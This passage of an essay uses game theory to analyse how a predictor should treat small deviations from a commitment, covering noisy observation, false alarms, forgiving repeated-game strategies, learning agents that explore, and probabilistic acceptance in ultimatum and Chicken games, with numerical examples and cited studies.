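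Occasional defection keeps the signal informative here, much as it keeps checking worthwhile when checks cost money. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extend the analysis to more players. They show that, unless the payoffs produce exact ties, at least one equilibrium outcome under perfect observation is close to an equilibrium outcome under small noise.

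When observation is costly rather than noisy, the value of commitment depends largely on whether the follower can choose how closely to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that a small cost of observing the leader removes this value in many games. But *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the second mover in a contest choose how precise a signal to pay for, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

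Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students in Berlin. A leader could make a committing move, which paid 4.80 marks if the follower went along with it, or the move in Bagwell's equilibrium, which paid 3.20 marks if the follower went along with that. The follower responded after seeing a signal of the leader's move. When 1% of signals were wrong, 13 of 20 leaders made the committing move in the first round and 19 of 20 made it in the fifth. When 10% were wrong, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a separate session of ten rounds, also with 10% wrong, it rose from 3 of 11 leaders to 9.

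Across all the rounds with noise, followers saw a signal of the committing move 212 times and responded as if the leader had done something else only 16 times. Leaders learned that followers usually believed the signal, and they kept committing. The groups were small and the leaders committed to a single action rather than a probability, but the results give little support to the idea that slight noise destroys commitment in practice.

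### Learning a probability from a few observations

A commitment to act with a certain probability is harder to observe, because each encounter reveals only one action. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a leader who commits to a mixed strategy and a follower who sees N actions drawn from it. The follower treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and plays a best response to them.

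Alice faces this problem if Bob has to infer her checking rate from her record. Suppose he looks at her last 100 deals and cooperates if she checked at least 80 of the robots. If her true rate is exactly 80%, he finds fewer than 80 checks, and so defects, 44% of the time. Her average payoff falls from 18.4 to about 0.8.

A longer record doesn't solve this, since the observed rate would still fall below 80% almost half the time. Muthukumar and Sahai prove a general version of this result for leaders with two actions. If the ideal commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff drops suddenly when the follower switches response, the ideal commitment yields less than its theoretical payoff, and the gap doesn't shrink to zero as N grows.

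The proposed solution is to move the commitment slightly away from the point at which the follower would switch. If Alice checks 90% of robots, the chance that Bob finds fewer than 80 checks in 100 deals is below 0.1%. The extra checks lower her payoff by only 0.2, and she makes about 18.2.

The margin has to be large compared with the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If m is the number of dimensions of the leader's strategy, Muthukumar and Sahai show that the gap between the leader's payoff and the ideal is at most of the order of

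(m/N)ᵃ

plus a term that shrinks exponentially in a power of N. The exponent a can be anything below 1/2, and the constants depend on the game. In other words, a record four times as long roughly halves the gap. Their simulations of random games between a defender and an attacker with five possible targets showed the same rate.

A commitment to a single action needs no margin because the follower can't misread it. Alice could check every robot, which would give her 18. That is only 0.4 less than the ideal, and avoiding any misunderstanding may well be worth that loss.

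A leader can sometimes gain from being misread. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, a leader who randomises equally between two actions expects 1/2 from a fully informed follower but 3/4 from one who has seen a single action and relies too much on it. They prove that such gains are limited. Even the best commitment can't beat the ideal payoff by more than

C · n · √(m/N),

where n is the number of responses open to the follower and C depends on the game.

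The same reasoning applies to Bob when Alice judges his robot by its record. Suppose she looks at 100 past runs and trusts the robot if it defected in no more than a sixth of them. When she could read the robot's probabilities, Bob's best choice was a robot that defects one time in six. That robot now fails her test about half the time and earns him only 16.5, less than a fully reliable robot would. A robot that defects 10% of the time passes the test 98% of the time and earns him 27.4, which is close to the best he can do.

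Bob's caution benefits Alice. She makes 7.8 from the 10% robot, but would make nothing if she knew the probabilities exactly. If she looks at 1,000 runs instead of 100, Bob can safely raise the defection rate to about 14%, and her payoff falls to 3.2. So a predictor who tolerates any deviation worth tolerating can do worse with a better estimate of the deviation probability.

### False alarms

All the calculations with fines have assumed that Alice never accuses a cooperative robot. Suppose each check wrongly reports a defection with probability a. After an alarm she walks out and the court fines Bob, so if he always cooperates he expects

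20 − qa(20 + F).

If Alice keeps her checking rate fixed, the fine F can't exceed 20/(qa) − 20, because Bob will deal with her only if his expected payoff is at least zero. When she checks 80% of robots and 1% of checks give a false alarm, the limit is 2,480, or about $2.5 million. If 10% give a false alarm, it drops to 230. A higher fine would drive away people who fully intend to cooperate.

The limit is looser if she checks less often as the fine rises. To deter Bob, she then needs a checking rate of

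q = 80 / (100 + F − a(20 + F)).

As F grows, the average cost of false alarms to an honest Bob approaches 80a/(1 − a). At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this is only about 0.8, so even an enormous fine wouldn't put him off if he cared only about averages. Above 20%, however, the average cost can exceed the 20 he makes from cooperating, and the fine can't be higher than

100(1 − a) / (5a − 1).

For a false-alarm rate of 25%, the limit is 300.

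Averages don't show what happens to the few people who trigger a false alarm. With a fine of 7,900 ($7.9 million), Alice has to check only about 1% of robots, and an honest Bob has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of owing it. If he dislikes risk, he may refuse to take part well before the limit. If he owns only $1 million, any part of the fine beyond that has no effect on him.

A court may also be reluctant to impose such a fine. Becker mentions that severe punishments may make judges and juries unwilling to convict. Suppose the fine is 700 but the court imposes it on only a quarter of the defectors Alice catches. Ignoring false alarms, she has to check 29% of robots, compared with 20% for a fine of 300 that the court always imposes.

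The reluctance would be reasonable. If Alice's commitment to checking works perfectly, Bob never defects, so every alarm is false. Without such a commitment, Bob still defects sometimes. A false-alarm rate of 1% makes each check slightly less valuable to Alice and raises Bob's defection rate from 2% to 2.2%. About three alarms in ten are then false. Letting Alice keep the fines would reduce defection, as before, but it would also let her profit from false alarms.

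Alice can reduce the problem by checking again after an alarm. If the errors are independent, both checks will be wrong only once in 10,000 times, and the second check adds less than 0.02 to her average costs. With a checking rate of 80%, the limit on the fine rises a hundredfold. The second check doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the first.

Long series of tests are especially prone to false alarms. Suppose Alice requires 299 clean runs, and her equipment wrongly records one cooperative run in 1,000 as a defection. She would reject 26% of fully reliable robots, at an average loss of 5.2 each. If she required only four runs, which is enough to deter Bob, she would reject 0.4% of them.

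## Deviations the agent cannot avoid

So far, Bob could always send a fully reliable robot if Alice gave him a reason to. A commenter on *Cheating Omega* answered the strict rule with "1 is not a probability". Even an agent that can read its own source code can't rule out an outside force changing its choice, so it can never qualify for the million and does best to take both boxes.

The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose an agent's unavoidable deviation, the lowest deviation probability it can reach, is one in a million. Under a strict rule the second box is empty whatever the agent does, so its expected payoff is 1,000ε dollars, where ε is the probability that it takes both boxes. That payoff is highest when ε is 1, so the agent always takes both boxes, even though it could have taken only one 999,999 times in a million.

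Lowering the requirement to 99.95% solves the problem for agents that can get ε below 0.05%. The downside is small, because these agents gain at most 50 cents by deviating as often as the requirement allows. But an agent that can't get ε below 0.1% still doesn't qualify, so it still takes both boxes.

In the trust game, a strict Alice refuses both a robot that defects 1% of the time and one that always defects. If Bob can't get the defection rate below 1%, he earns nothing from either robot, and any effort he puts into reliability is wasted. If he also thinks Alice will occasionally trust a robot by mistake, he sends the one that always defects, because on those occasions it earns him 100, while the 1% robot earns him 20.8 on average.

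Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, describes the same problem in criminal law. He argues against making every punishment as heavy as possible, which Becker's arithmetic seems to support, because doing so removes marginal deterrence, the extra punishment an offender risks by committing a worse offence. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Stigler adds that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces what they can gain by obeying the law. A Bob who can't get below 1% is in a similar position under a strict rule, since he loses Alice's trust however hard he tries.

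A graded rule can also lack marginal deterrence. Alice's earlier limit, r(ε) < 1/(1 + 4ε), only ensures that every imperfect robot earns Bob less than a perfect one. Suppose she trusts every imperfect robot with a deviation probability of up to 1/6 55% of the time. This satisfies the limit, and Bob will build a perfect robot if he can. But if he can't get the deviation probability below 1%, he expects 11.4 from a robot that deviates 1% of the time and 18.3 from one that deviates one time in six. To keep him at 1%, Alice needs a rule under which his expected payoff keeps falling as ε rises. The rule r(ε) = 1 − 4ε achieves this, since he expects 19.97 at 1%, 19.87 at 2% and 19.20 at 5%.

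### One population under three rules

How much Alice loses by being strict depends on how many agents can't avoid some chance of deviating. Suppose a share f of agents can't get that chance below 1%, while the rest can send fully reliable robots. All of them know her rule and want to earn as much as they can. The comparison below is arithmetic on the trust game, not a published result.

Two of the averages are the same as for the production-line robots. Alice averages 20(1 − f) under a strict rule. She averages 18.8 under an allowance, which is a tolerant rule with its threshold set at the unavoidable deviation, because the agents that could have avoided deviating also deviate by 1%.

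Under the graded rule, she makes 20 from each agent who can reach zero. She trusts the others 1/1.04 of the time, or about 96.2%, and makes 18.8/1.04 = 18.08 from each of them. Her average is

20(1 − f) + 18.08f = 20 − 1.92f.

The table shows her average under each rule.

| Share that can't get below 1% | Strict | Graded | 1% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| 5% | 19.0 | 19.9 | 18.8 |
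| 25% | 15.0 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 19.0 | 18.8 |
| 75% | 5.0 | 18.6 | 18.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 18.1 | 18.8 |

As before, the allowance beats the strict rule when f is above 6%. It beats the graded rule when 1.92f is above 1.2, which means f is above about 62%. The graded rule beats the strict one whenever anyone has an unavoidable deviation.

Alice can't improve on these results by trusting 1% robots, say, 98% of the time. If she trusts them more than 96.2% of the time, the agents who could reach zero prefer to send a 1% robot, and she then does best to trust 1% robots every time.

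The same calculation works for other unavoidable deviations. If some agents can't get below u, the allowance costs Alice 120u on every robot. The graded rule costs her roughly 200u on each robot from those agents, made up of 120u from the deviations themselves and 80u from the deals she turns down. More exactly, the allowance is better than the graded rule when f is above

0.6 × (1 + 4u),

and better than the strict rule when f is above 6u. With an unavoidable deviation of 5%, these thresholds are 72% and 30%.

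An allowance also requires Alice to know u. If u differs between agents, any single allowance will be too low for some, whom she turns away, and too high for others, who raise their deviation probabilities to meet it. A graded rule avoids this problem as long as each agent's payoff keeps falling as ε rises, because each agent then does best by making ε as low as it can.

### Choices passed off as accidents

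Alice would do better still if she could tell which agents have an unavoidable deviation. She could then trust their 1% robots every time and insist on full reliability from everyone else, for an average payoff of 20 − 1.2f. But this would gain her at most about 0.45, or $450 a robot, over the better of the other rules. Examining the robot lowers her payoff by 2, so an investigation that cost as much would never be worth it.

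It would also give Bob a reason to lie. He makes an extra 0.8 if Alice believes he can't do better than 1%, so he might build the robot to make its deviations look like faults.

A record of past deals doesn't solve this problem. Stigler compares setting a penalty to statistical inference, in which the court estimates a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of behaviour. A first offence may be almost accidental, so it calls for a light penalty, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. Suppose Alice follows this advice by excusing one defection in each block of twenty deals, but stops dealing with Bob after a second. A robot with a 1% accident rate defects at least twice in only 1.7% of blocks, while one that defects 10% of the time reaches two defections in 61% of blocks.

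The rule works well if the robot's behaviour doesn't depend on it. But if Bob knows the rule, he can wait for the last deal in each block and have the robot defect if it hasn't already done so by accident. The robot then defects about 5% of the time, and Bob makes about 24 per deal while Alice makes about 14. Alice can't show that any particular defection was deliberate.

Whether a deviation is avoidable may also depend on how much it costs to remove. Removing a 1% deviation raises Alice and Bob's combined payoff from 39.6 to 40. If better parts for the robot would cost Bob more than 0.4 per deal, they are jointly better off keeping the deviation, even though he could remove it.

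If Alice could make Bob pay $120,000 every time the robot defects, she wouldn't need to know why it defected. The payment covers the stolen money and her lost profit, so she makes $20,000 whether or not the robot defects. Bob loses $20,000 when it defects instead of gaining $20,000, so each percentage point of deviation costs him $400. He would therefore remove deviations exactly when doing so is worthwhile for the two of them together. Collecting the money is difficult, though, because a $120,000 deposit would be larger than the loan Bob came to ask for. An insurer that can assess the robot might pay in his place, and would charge about $1,200 per deal to cover a robot that defects 1% of the time.

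### Punishing bad luck

If Bob comes back for one deal after another, Alice can respond to each defection without examining the robot or asking why it happened. Suppose she refuses to deal with him for the next n rounds and then starts again. With a deviation probability of ε in each deal, his average payoff per round is

(20 + 80ε) / (1 + nε).

With n = 4, Bob's average is exactly 20 for every ε, so a four-round break has the same effect as the limit on the graded rule. Alice trades in 1/(1 + 4ε) of all rounds, even though she never learns ε. With n = 5, Bob's average falls as ε rises, so a patient Bob keeps his deviation probability as low as he can, whether that minimum is zero or 1%.

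The breaks cost Alice money. If Bob can't get his rate of accidental defection below 1%, she makes 17.9 per round instead of 18.8. Alice knows that every break punishes an accident, because Bob never defects on purpose. She still has to impose the breaks, because if she stopped, he would start defecting deliberately.

Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) built a model of cartels on this idea. The firms agree to keep output low, but each can see only the market price, and a low price may mean either that a rival has secretly produced more or that demand has fallen. When the price drops below a trigger level, all the firms return to competitive output for a fixed period. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so only falls in demand set off these price wars.

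These punishments are more credible than a refusal to trust a robot known to be 99% reliable, because Alice and Bob are each playing a best response to the other. During a break, Bob expects Alice to walk out, so he has no reason to send a cooperative robot. As long as he might send one that defects, she is right to walk out. They could still be tempted to agree to skip the rest of the break, which would make both better off that day but weaken the deterrent afterwards.

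How long Alice stops trading after a deviation matters a great deal. The repeated-game version of a strict rule is to never resume cooperation after a defection, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger, or Grim. If Alice played Grim against a robot with a 1% accident rate, she would trade for an average of 100 rounds and then never earn anything again.

### Generous tit-for-tat

Punishing accidents is more dangerous when both sides do it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Evolutionary games on graphs* recounts that Anatol Rapoport proposed the strategy and that it won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake occurs.

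In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If each move goes wrong with the same small probability, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. They then average 2.25 per round instead of 3, the same as if they chose by tossing coins. A lower error rate delays this decline but doesn't change the final average.

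Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that always cooperates after the other player cooperates and cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. If q is too high, the other player can gain by defecting. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone.

- A player who defects once gains T − R. In the next round, the other player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the defector R − S. Defecting doesn't pay if T − R is at most (1 − q)(R − S).
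- A player who always defects gets T with probability q and P otherwise. This doesn't pay if qT + (1 − q)P is at most R.

The highest safe level of forgiveness is the smaller of the two resulting limits:

q = min{ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }.

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so q is 1/3. A defection gains 2 but brings a two-thirds chance of losing 3, so the expected loss equals the gain. Alice's graded rule uses the same arithmetic, but the player here reacts to an action that has already happened rather than to a predicted probability.

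When q is 1/3, each mistake leads on average to two further defections before cooperation resumes. If 1% of moves go wrong, two generous players cooperate about 97% of the time and average about 2.97 points per round. Forgiving less often would make deliberate defection clearly unprofitable, but it would also prolong each run of defections.

Simulations of evolving populations suggest how much error cooperation can survive. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who take turns to move and sometimes make the opposite move by mistake. They found that forgiveness helps keep cooperation stable when some players exploit others. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), every new strategy must cooperate with a probability between ε and 1 − ε, whatever happened before, so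 no player can be fully reliable. In some games the populations fell short of the best available payoff once ε reached about 1%. A deviation that is trivial in a single deal can therefore do real damage when everyone sometimes deviates and reacts to the deviations of others.

### Judging strangers by a few past actions

Alice may meet Bob only once, but she can ask how he treated other people. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models a large population whose members meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before each game, each player sees a small random sample of the other's past actions. A few members are committed types, who follow a fixed pattern of behaviour whether or not it benefits them.

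Heller and Mohlin show that full cooperation can be stable when each player sees at least two of their partner's past actions and defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. If players also respond only to this sample, there is essentially one way to sustain full cooperation. Everyone cooperates with a partner whose sample contains no defections and defects against a partner whose sample contains two or more, while a single defection brings punishment only some of the time.

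Both simpler policies fail. If everyone excused a single defection, a player could defect very rarely at almost no risk. The player's gain grows in proportion to the probability of defecting, but the chance that two defections appear in one small sample grows only with the square of that probability. Alice's rule of trusting a robot that passes two tests out of three has the same weakness.

If everyone punished a single defection, defections would spread. When players each see two of their partner's past actions, an average of two future partners see each defection. Both would defect in response, two more partners would see each of those defections, and so on until cooperation collapsed.

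Heller and Mohlin work out an example in which each player sees two actions. Mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −3. The committed types choose at random each time. A partner whose sample shows one defection is a committed type with probability 1/3, and so has a 1/6 chance of defecting now. Defecting against such a partner gains, on average,

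5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 3 = 4/3.

But on average, two future partners will see that defection. If a share p of the population punishes single defections, and each punishment lowers the defector's payoff by 4, the expected loss is 8p. This equals the gain from defecting when p = 1/6. So one-sixth of normal players punish a single defection and five-sixths overlook it. If too few punish, punishing yields a higher payoff than overlooking, and the share who punish rises again.

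Even with this much restraint, punishment causes much of the harm. In the example, normal players commit half of all defections, always in response to something they saw. The results also hold if players sometimes make mistakes or misread a past action, as long as a few committed types remain.

Cooperation also depends on whether observers can tell punishment from an unprovoked defection. If they see only that a past deal ended in conflict, and can't tell who caused it, cooperation can be stable only when the gain from defecting against a cooperator is less than half the loss it inflicts. The same limit applies when observers see both players' moves. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation is easiest to sustain when observers can't see how a player acted against a defector. Punishing a defector then doesn't damage a player's reputation, and cooperation can be stable in any prisoner's dilemma.

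### How people respond to errors

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment on what people do when they can't tell a partner's mistakes from choices. At Harvard, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game continued with the same partner with probability 7/8. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew this rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they never learned whether a partner's defection was intended.

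When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. With higher benefits, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. To see how the errors affected play, Fudenberg and colleagues also ran the highest-benefit game with lower error rates.

| Error rate | Cooperation overall | Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
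|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were much more willing to overlook a first defection when it might have been an error, and many later wrote that this was their reason. They cooperated about as much when one move in sixteen was an error as when there were no errors.

Lenient strategies also scored well. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using and calculated how each would score against that mix. The table shows the expected points per game at an error rate of 1/8, for four ratios of benefit to cost. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row.

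| Strategy | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Grim | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Always cooperate | −1.3 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 28.1 |

At the highest benefit, Grim earned about a fifth less than tit-for-two-tats. At the lowest benefit, the order was nearly reversed, because so many other players defected that patience was not rewarded.

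Tit-for-two-tats can be exploited in the way Heller and Mohlin describe. If everyone used it, a player could do better by alternating between defection and cooperation, and each defection would look like an isolated error. Some people reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would blame the computer. But Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that at most 2% of players in any treatment cooperated once and then always defected, a share they couldn't distinguish from zero. Strategies that opened with a defection and then became lenient would have earned slightly more than any strategy people commonly used, but almost nobody tried them.

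So leniency worked partly because few people exploited it. A Bob who calculates his best response would be more likely to exploit it. The experimenters also imposed the errors, so participants could not inflate the error rate. But the behaviour seems robust. FORRT's replication atlas entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

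### Agents that have to experiment

When the benefit of cooperating was highest, 16% of players in the experiment still defected in more than 85% of all rounds, although defecting earned much less than cooperating. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players tried cooperation so rarely that they never found out how well it paid.

An agent that learns from experience has to avoid this trap by exploring, which means sometimes choosing an action it doesn't currently think is best. To a predictor, exploration is another source of deviation, because an agent committed to cooperating will occasionally break its commitment to see what happens.

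A strict predictor can prevent an agent from ever trying out a deviation. Suppose the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker breaks down in the desert repeatedly, and being left there is very unpleasant but not fatal. Each driver predicts perfectly and gives a lift only if the traveller will pay. The traveller has always paid, but now resolves to try not paying the next time it reaches town. The next driver foresees this and leaves it behind. Because the traveller never reaches town, it never carries out the experiment and its resolution stays in place, so every later driver leaves it behind too. This is called stuck exploration.

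The traveller can escape by tying the experiment to a date instead of to its next arrival. If it plans not to pay on the first of the month, it gets no lift that day and goes home on the second. It still never learns what it is like to reach town and keep the money, because its records contain only days when it got a lift and paid, and days when nobody would take it.

What the traveller learns from these records depends on how it reasons. If it treats its own plans as evidence, it can notice that drivers refuse it exactly when it intends not to pay, and conclude that they are predicting it. A traveller that models the world as separate from its own decision-making has no direct way to draw this conclusion. It will notice that the refusals follow an odd pattern, but it may attribute them to the date and conclude that drivers are less friendly on the first of the month.

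A strict driver who can see only probabilities will never take a traveller that explores at random 1% of the time. The traveller stays in the desert even on days when it would have paid, so it can't learn that paying gets it home. The driver also loses money, because with a fare of $1,000 and costs of $100, this traveller would bring in an average profit of $890 a trip.

A more tolerant driver lets the traveller learn, but the traveller may learn the wrong thing. On the rare occasions when it doesn't pay, it ends up in town with an extra $1,000. If it compares only the results of single acts, it will conclude that not paying is better, just as the learning programs that Bell and colleagues studied drifted towards taking both boxes. To learn that it does better by being reliable, it has to compare whole policies, for example by exploring 1% of the time for one long period and 5% for another,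 and counting how often it gets a lift in each.

A graded rule makes that comparison informative. Suppose a lift is worth $11,000 to the traveller, and the driver offers one with probability 1 − ε. The traveller makes an average of about $9,910 a day if it fails to pay 1% of the time and $9,550 if it fails to pay 5% of the time. Daily earnings vary widely by chance, so the traveller would need a few hundred days at each rate to be reasonably sure of the difference. Under a strict rule it would make nothing at either rate, so it couldn't tell which was better.

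An agent can reduce its exploration rate as it learns, unlike its accident rate. A predictor could therefore offer an allowance that shrinks over time, perhaps 1% for the first hundred deals and 0.1% after that. But this rewards agents for appearing inexperienced. If Bob can replace his robot after every hundred deals and present the new one as a beginner, he can keep the 1% allowance indefinitely.

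## Answering demands for more than a fair share

In bargaining, an agent can deviate by asking for slightly more than its fair share. Suppose Alice thinks that she and Bob should divide some money evenly, and he asks for 60%. She can see what he wants, so she doesn't need to estimate a probability, but her choice is much the same as with the 99% robot. She can refuse, accept, or respond in a way that leaves Bob slightly worse off than if he had asked for half.

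Economists study this choice with the ultimatum game. Bob, the proposer, suggests how to divide $10. Alice, the responder, accepts or refuses, and if she refuses, they both get nothing. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) compares the game to a used-car sale with only one seller and one buyer. If the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, a sale creates a gain of $3,000, and the price determines how they split it. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 leaves the seller a tenth of the gain.

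Once Bob has offered Alice $1, she gains a dollar by accepting and nothing by refusing. She should accept according to both causal and evidential decision theory, and if Bob knows that she will, he has no reason to offer more. If she instead refuses anything below $5, he does best to offer $5. But with that policy, they would both get nothing if Bob sincerely believed her fair share was $4.99.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

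Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a rule between these two in a novel, where children learn it by dividing 12 sweets. If one child proposes to keep 7 and give away 5, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets, the number an even split would give. For an 8:4 split, the other child accepts with a probability a little further below 6/8, so that the proposer expects less from asking for 8 than from asking for 7.

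The LessWrong post *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates the rule for splitting $10. If Bob wants to keep $6, Alice accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so his expected payoff is just under $5.

This is the graded rule in another setting. When a refusal leaves Bob with nothing, he expects to lose by deviating as long as the probability of acceptance is below his fair payoff divided by the payoff he is trying to get. In the trust game, that ratio is 20/(20 + 80ε), which is the limit on Alice's trust calculated earlier. If Bob asks for x dollars more than his fair $5, the ratio is 5/(5 + x).

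The table compares the three policies, with Alice's average payoff first. As in the earlier tables, the graded column uses the limit itself.

| Bob asks for | Alice accepts everything | Alice refuses every unfair offer | Limit on acceptance | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 100% | 5, 5 |
| $6 | 4, 6 | 0, 0 | 83.3% | 3.33, 5 |
| $7 | 3, 7 | 0, 0 | 71.4% | 2.14, 5 |
| $8 | 2, 8 | 0, 0 | 62.5% | 1.25, 5 |
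| $9 | 1, 9 | 0, 0 | 55.6% | 0.56, 5 |

Bob asks for $9 if Alice accepts everything, and for $5 if she either follows the graded rule or refuses to take less than half. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that the graded rule therefore gives Bob no better incentive than a plain refusal. That is true if Bob knows the rule and calculates correctly. But if he makes an unfair offer anyway, perhaps by mistake, the graded rule is better for Alice, who makes $3.33 on average from a $4 offer instead of nothing.

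Bob's payoff should also keep falling as he asks for more, for the same reason that the penalty in the trust game should keep rising. *Ultimatum Game* suggests that Alice accept an offer of q dollars, where q is below 5, with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

Bob then expects about $4.99 if he asks for $6 and $4.97 if he asks for $9. He always does slightly better by making a fairer offer.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* also describes an employee at a financial technology company who tried the idea at work. The employee told their boss in advance how likely they would be to stay after each possible performance rating. The chance was 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put them on an improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll, although the employee had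 offered a way to verify it. Another commenter warned that in most workplaces this would look like a nasty trick and the employee would lose people's trust.

### When the responder is greedy

Alice can also try to use random refusals to get more than half. One commenter on the same post asked why she shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share Bob offers her. Bob's best reply is to offer two-thirds of the money, which Alice accepts four times in nine. He makes $1.48 on average and she makes $2.96, about $2 less than she would get from an even split.

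She would do better to announce that she will accept $9 or more and refuse anything less. If Bob plays a best response, he gives her $9 and keeps $1. To avoid encouraging such announcements, he needs a graded rule of his own. *Ultimatum Game* suggests that he offer the $9 at most 55% of the time. If he makes an offer she will refuse in the remaining cases, her expected payoff is at most $4.95, slightly less than the $5 she would get by accepting an even split.

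### When refusal is a disaster

A refusal causes a crash in Chicken, whereas in the ultimatum game it only cancels the deal. Suppose both drivers get −100 if they crash and 0 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. A fair arrangement could be to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each driver an average of 2.

Bob throws his steering wheel out of the window instead. If Alice swerves with probability p, he expects

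5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100.

Bob's average payoff is less than the 2 he would get from the coin toss when p is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. So Alice can give in 97% of the time, which gives Bob 1.85 on average, and still make the commitment unprofitable.

For any game of this kind, let F be the demander's fair payoff, D the payoff he demands and N his payoff if the other side refuses. Giving in doesn't reward the demand as long as

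p < (F − N) / (D − N).

The more a refusal hurts Bob, the less often Alice has to refuse. But a crash hurts her too. If Bob has already thrown out his steering wheel and she swerves 97% of the time, her average payoff is −3.97. That is far better than the −100 she gets if she never swerves, but almost 3 worse than the −1 she gets if she always does.

### Bargains that leave both sides worse off

The idea of accepting an unfair deal without rewarding it goes back to Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). It describes two agents that know each other's source code and play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over four rounds, each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always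 defect.

Suppose your opponent will cooperate in three rounds if you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and the opponent 14. Accepting is better than getting 8, but if you accept, other players will offer you the same deal. Yudkowsky argues that you should refuse this deal but can safely accept one that gives you 10 and the opponent 11. Compared with 12 each, you lose 2 and the opponent loses 1, so the opponent gains nothing by insisting on a different idea of fairness.

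You can prepare a series of such concessions, each worse for both sides than the one before. The series might start at 100 each, then go to 98 for you and 99 for the opponent, then 96 and 98. If the opponent does the same from its own starting point, the two series should meet unless someone's idea of fairness is badly skewed.

The 2013 proposal lacked a way to create these intermediate deals when nobody offers them. In the ultimatum game, the only outcomes are Bob's split and no deal. Accepting an offer with some probability produces an average outcome between the two. For example, you could accept the 9:14 deal with a probability just under 2/3 and otherwise defect throughout. The opponent would then average just under 12, and you would average almost 8.67.

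In the comments, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful solution, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. If you think 12 each is fair and the opponent thinks 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair, you get 11 and the opponent gets 12. Both of you do better than with 10 and 11. The weakness is that your payoff no longer depends on what you claim, so you lose nothing by claiming more.

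Another commenter imagined "pirates", who choose whatever hurts the other side most when their own payoff is unaffected. A tiny penalty is enough to deter them, so Alice should accept a $4 offer with a probability slightly below 5/6 instead of exactly 5/6. A heavier penalty gives others more reason to adopt your idea of fairness, but wastes more when they sincerely disagree.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalised and generalised the 2013 proposal. It gives each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

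### Two overlapping claims on a pie

So far, one side has made a demand and the other has responded. In a commitment race, the contest to commit first described in *The Commitment Races problem*, both sides may make demands before seeing each other's. For this case, the 2025 LessWrong post that compared immovable agents to rocks with ultimatums proposes using partial destruction instead of chance.

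Two sides each commit to taking a share of a pie. If they both ask for 49%, there is no conflict. Suppose they both ask for 51% and at first take half each. Each side has also committed to two penalties:

- It destroys whatever the other side holds above 49%.
- It then destroys half a percentage point more of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%.

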